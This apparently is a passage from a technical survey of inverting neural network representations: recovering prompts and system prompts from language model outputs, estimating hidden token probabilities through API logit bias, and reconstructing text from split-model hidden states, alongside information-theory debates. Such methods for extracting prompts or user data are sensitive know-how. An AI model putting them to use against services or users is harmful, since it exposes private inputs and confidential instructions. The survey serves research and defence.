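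The search looks for any prompt that reproduces the answers, whether or not it matches the original wording. Suhail and colleagues ran it on their 100 ShareGPT prompts, and the recovered prompts scored only 2.4 on BLEU. When they put those prompts back into the target model, the new answers had a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the original answers, about the same as with their own method. The wording of the answers matched much less well, with a BLEU score of 14.4 compared with 64.9 for their method. The search had apparently found prompts on the right subject, which may be enough to get similar answers but not to learn what a user wrote.

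### Real services and simulated ones

The studies differ in how closely they resemble an attack on a commercial product:

| Study | What the attacker sees | Source of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | Llama 2 and GPT-2, run locally |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for up to 64 tokens | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, open models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 answers | Open models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service |
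| Ye and colleagues | One or eight answers, plus the weights | Open models |
| Suhail and colleagues | One answer | Open models, and GPT-4o |
| Li and Klabjan | Five answers | Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service |

Commercial services rarely report all the probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes work them out. Some services let users set a logit bias, which is added to a chosen token's logit. If the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another has a logit of 2, the second becomes the most likely once its bias exceeds 3. The attacker can find the difference between the two logits as precisely as needed by trying different biases and halving the range of possible values each time.

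Doing this for all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 with 16 bits of precision takes about 512,000 queries. Morris and colleagues tested the procedure on a local copy of Llama 2 that imitated such a service. The compression in PILS reduces the number of tokens to measure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 probabilities would be enough, instead of 100,277, but they did not carry out the attack. A service can prevent the attack by removing the logit bias option, which some had done by 2025.

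The experiments with text used commercial models, but only older ones, the most recent being GPT-4o. Suhail and colleagues trained an inverter on Qwen3-0.6B and applied it to GPT-4o's answers. It recovered the wording of prompts much less well than it did for Qwen, but the recovered prompts kept enough of the original meaning to produce similar answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on system prompts that others had already collected from the GPT Store. They gave these prompts to a model through OpenAI's programming interface instead of attacking the actual apps. This let them compare each recovered prompt with the original. But a real app may also search documents, call other software or filter its answers, and the experiment doesn't show how well output2prompt would work on answers that depend on these steps.

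## Whether recovered information is information the model uses

Recovering a prompt from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model has learned to preserve prompts, because the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already holds for a model with random starting weights, which can't complete a sentence.

Exact recovery doesn't depend on training either. SipIt only requires different candidate tokens to produce different hidden states at each position, and a model with random weights almost certainly meets that condition. Given enough numerical precision, the search should therefore recover a prompt from an untrained GPT-2 as exactly as from a trained one. Training could still change the margin between these states, and so how much noise the search can tolerate, but we can't detect that change from a 100% recovery rate on the trained model alone.

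### Mutual information without collisions

Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, has the same weakness. For an input X and a hidden state T, it is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T).

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X before anyone sees the hidden state T, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one it is.

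Suppose a layer turns these four inputs into the values 0, 0.001, 5 and 9. Each value identifies its input, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the next layer turns them into 0, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, the mutual information is still 2 bits, although the values are now almost equal. It falls only when different inputs give the same value. If the first two inputs both gave 0, one bit of uncertainty would remain whenever the value was 0, which is half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits.

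If a deterministic network is injective on a discrete set of inputs, the mutual information between the input X and each layer is the input's entropy, H(X), whatever the weights. Each layer's hidden state T identifies the input and therefore contains as much information about the label Y as the input does, so I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). By this measure, an untrained network's hidden states are as informative about what a photograph shows as a trained network's.

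Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for inputs from a discrete set, every layer has the same mutual information with the input for almost all weights, even if deeper layers have fewer units. This applies when the activation function always rises, as the S-shaped tanh does. For inputs that vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite at every layer, so it can't rank the layers in either case.

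### The dispute over compression

An influential account of deep learning relied on measurements of this quantity. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks on a task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns). The layers first gained information about the labels, then lost information about the input for most of the training. The researchers called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

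If the layers had no collisions, the true value would have stayed at 12 bits. The measured value could change because Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby first sorted each unit's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. Two inputs whose outputs fell into the same intervals then counted as identical. A single unit that computes tanh(wx) shows the effect, with −2, −1, 1 and 2 as equally likely inputs:

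| Weight w | Outputs | Intervals occupied | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

As the weight grows, the measured information rises and then falls. In every row, the four exact outputs differ from one another, so the true value is always 2 bits.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) analysed a similar one-unit model and repeated the original experiment. Tanh networks showed both phases, but in ReLU layers the information about the input only rose. Networks compressed about as much when every training step used all the data, which removes the randomness of small batches. Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for performing well on new data.

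Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognised the problem with deterministic functions and proposed treating them as slightly noisy. Saxe and colleagues object that neither the noise nor the intervals are part of the network, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

Goldfeld and colleagues answered this objection by adding random noise to every hidden unit during training and use. A moderate amount left the number of errors on MNIST unchanged, at about 50. The noise makes mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. In a tanh network, mutual information fell when hidden states from the same class gathered into tight clusters, because the noise then made them hard to tell apart. A penalty on the weights that prevented this clustering also prevented the fall in mutual information, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

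The original measurements therefore detected a real change in the distances between hidden states, but no loss of information. Saxe and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete, because Goldfeld and colleagues constructed an example in which leaky ReLU units compress too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) again reports compression, but notes that such values are highly sensitive to the estimation method.

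Measuring only the total information about the input can also hide which information changes. In one of Saxe and colleagues' experiments, some input elements were irrelevant to the task. During training, the measured information about those elements fell while the total information about the input rose.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract. If V is that family, the usable information that a hidden state T provides about a property Y is

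I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | T).

H_V(Y | T) is the lowest average prediction error that any decoder in V can reach when given T. The error on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder assigned to the correct value. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average error without T, so the measure excludes what a decoder could predict without it. If V contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

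Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label indicates whether they are equal. A linear decoder adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Its best prediction here is always 50%, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the product ab, which is 1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they aren't, a linear decoder can predict the label perfectly and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit at both layers.

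Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. The measure is also consistent with the earlier finding that images were easier to reconstruct from RepVGG's third layer than from its second.

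Usable information also depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but seem infeasible to reverse, so the input provides far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input. A language model's last hidden state may be an example. In theory it identifies the whole text, but trained decoders have so far recovered the text only approximately.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. For a family of decoders of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The choice of family still matters, because a simple decoder may miss a pattern and a very flexible one may overfit. The measure also doesn't identify what the model uses, since the model's later layers may compute something different from what the decoder computes.

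### Classifying without discarding the image

Reconstructions from deep layers of image classifiers are often blurred, and many researchers believed that networks classify well because they gradually discard irrelevant detail. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested whether discarding detail is necessary by building a classifier that can't discard anything before its final step.

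Each block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = v and v′ = u + F(v).

F can be any function, such as several convolutional layers with ReLU, because reversing the block doesn't require inverting F. To reverse the block, set v = u′ and then u = v′ − F(u′). For example, if F squares its input, the pair (3, 2) becomes (2, 7). Going backwards, v is 2 and u is 7 − 4 = 3, even though 2 and −2 have the same square.

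Ordinary classifiers shrink the image as it passes through, usually by keeping only some of the values. i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, so the image becomes smaller but each position holds more numbers. The network loses information only after the last block, when it averages over positions, applies ReLU and computes the 1,000 class scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. One adds extra channels filled with zeros at the start, which makes it injective but much larger. The other keeps the number of values constant, so every possible hidden state also corresponds to exactly one input:

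| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, with extra channels | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, constant size | 26.7% | 29 million |

The larger version matched ResNet's accuracy but used about seven times as many parameters. With a similar number of parameters to RevNet, the invertible network was 1.5 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues had tried few training settings and expect that further tuning could narrow the gap. A network can classify ImageNet about as well as an ordinary one while keeping all the information in the image until the final step.

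i-RevNet's hidden states still became easier to classify with depth. Images of the same class moved closer together and different classes moved apart, much like the clusters in Goldfeld and colleagues' networks. The exact inverse is also very sensitive to small changes in the hidden state along many directions. A trained inverter applied to such a layer could therefore produce a blurred picture although the layer has lost nothing.

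### Different pictures with the same scores

The information that the final step ignores can be very important. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* examines this with an invertible classifier whose error on ImageNet was 29.5%, between the errors of two standard networks, VGG19 and ResNet18.

The researchers combined one photograph's 1,000 class scores with another photograph's remaining outputs, which the classifier ignores. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They looked fairly natural, unlike the noisy images that some classifiers confidently label as digits. The researchers also used gradient descent to find pictures with very different content but nearly equal scores for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the effect is not limited to invertible networks.

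A reconstruction can be accurate on ordinary photographs even though the scores permit very different images. The recombined pictures are therefore compatible with the convincing reconstructions that Teterwak and colleagues obtained from the scores of a ResNet-152. Among ordinary photographs, a set of scores may occur with only a narrow range of colours and objects, and a trained inverter learns that range. The recombined pictures pair scores and content that rarely occur together in a photograph.

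Training a classifier to resist small changes to its input can make this insensitivity worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but leave the prediction the same. Good reconstructions from a robust network's scores therefore do not guarantee that its decisions depend on the right features.

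### Subtracting what a decoder could guess

An inverter can recover some of the network's input without using the vector, so a recovery rate needs a baseline. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) shows how much that baseline can vary in split language models, where an attacker intercepts the hidden states that a user's device sends to a server.

In one experiment, they split GPT-2 after its sixth layer. The attacker used a linear map, fitted on known text, to turn each hidden state into a token vector, and chose the nearest token. The baseline was to guess the most common token in the known text every time. They tested 3,072 token positions for each kind of text:

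| Text | Baseline | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% | 44.63 points |
| Clinical notes written from templates | 6.25% | 100.00% | 93.75 points |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 2.64% | 63.25% | 60.61 points |

The attack recovered slightly more of the code than of the Wikipedia text, but its score is higher on the Wikipedia text after subtracting the baseline. A single token makes up a fifth of the code, so an attack could get much of that score without any information from the hidden states. Politis and Pappas report slightly larger differences, 46.78 points for the code and 62.79 for the Wikipedia text, because they use an upper estimate of the attack's success to allow for sampling error. That is sensible for deciding whether a defence is safe, but the plain difference is the better estimate of what the attack recovered.

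Guessing one token is a weak baseline for templated text. Suppose a note has 20 tokens and the template fixes 18 of them. A decoder that knows the template would get 90% right without seeing any hidden state, and a perfect attack would add only 10 points. The 93.75-point difference for the clinical notes may greatly overstate what came from the hidden states. Politis and Pappas say the result describes regular synthetic templates, not real clinical records. A stronger baseline would be a decoder with the same training and knowledge of likely text as the attack, but no access to the hidden states.

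Another control gives the attacker a signal from the wrong text. During training, the server sends back a gradient for each hidden state. In a separate experiment with 32-token passages, an attacker who read both the hidden states and these gradients recovered 97.38% of the tokens, compared with 94.20% from the hidden states alone. When Politis and Pappas substituted gradients from other documents, recovery was 93.91%, so the improvement depended on having the passage's own gradients. An inverter could be tested in the same way by giving it the hidden states of another text. Anything it still got right would have to come from its prior.

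A score below the baseline suggests a problem with the decoder. In one test, the user's device passed each hidden state through a fixed random projection that the attacker did not know about. The attacker recovered less than 1% of the tokens, although always guessing the most common token would have recovered almost 5%. The projected vectors made the decoder's guesses worse, so its failure doesn't prove that the vectors contained no information about the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the same effect for single examples, where usable information can be negative because the decoder would have done better without its input. The projection was also a poor defence, since it largely prevented the model from learning.

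### Comparing with an untrained network

To find out what training contributed, a researcher can train the same kind of inverter on a copy of the network with random weights. If the new inverter reconstructs inputs equally well, the network's design explains the result, and training need not have caused the network to preserve the information. If it does worse, training has made the information easier to extract, but the information may have been present before training.

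Goldfeld and colleagues made a related comparison with an MNIST classifier that had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They recorded only whether each hidden unit's output was positive. This was enough to distinguish nearly all of 10,000 test images in the hidden layers throughout training. The number of distinguishable images is therefore a very poor measure of what the network had learned.

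Distances between hidden states did change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the distances for images of the same digit with those for images of different digits, using random weights and then the weights after 1, 32 and 128 rounds of training. The fully connected layers separated the two sets of distances after a single round. The convolutional layers did little to separate them, and they suggest that the features learned in those layers are fairly generic.

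### Changing the information and watching the output

Even information that training has made easier to extract may have no effect on the model's answers. A researcher can test this directly by changing the information in the hidden state, without changing the rest of the state, and running the remaining layers. For example, if part of a hidden state seems to encode the subject's name, the researcher can replace it with the corresponding part from a sentence about someone else. If the model uses the name from that state, its answer should change to fit the other person.

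*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* gives a clear example of information that a decoder can read but the model doesn't use. The researchers trained an invertible network to tell whether a point with 100 coordinates lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, and it classified every point correctly. They then trained a second classifier on the outputs that the network's prediction didn't use. By changing only those outputs, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. The second classifier still classified these points correctly, so the unused outputs must have contained information about the radius.

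By design, these outputs can't affect the prediction. Surprisingly, training still left a lot of information about the class in them. The researchers attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label from its scores but doesn't penalise it for leaving relevant information elsewhere. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused outputs, while training the main network to make this impossible.

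Huang and colleagues' addition model does use the recovered information. Replacing the outputs of heads that held the hundreds digits changed the first digit of the answer. This is much stronger evidence than decoding the digits, because it connects them to the model's behaviour.

A privacy attacker doesn't need this evidence. If a stored hidden state reveals a patient's name, the harm is the same whether or not the model would have used the name. The intervention matters when someone cites information in the hidden state to explain the model's answer.

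When an intervention has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information. Suppose two units hold the same positive number and the next layer takes their maximum. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the number they share. Setting both to zero would reveal this dependence.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the altered hidden state may be one that no real input produces, and the later layers may respond to it unusually. Taking the replacement from another real input reduces this risk, but a mixture of two real hidden states can still be unlike either. The test is more convincing when the answer changes to the specific value expected from the replacement. If adding random noise of the same size doesn't produce that value, general disruption is unlikely to have caused the change.
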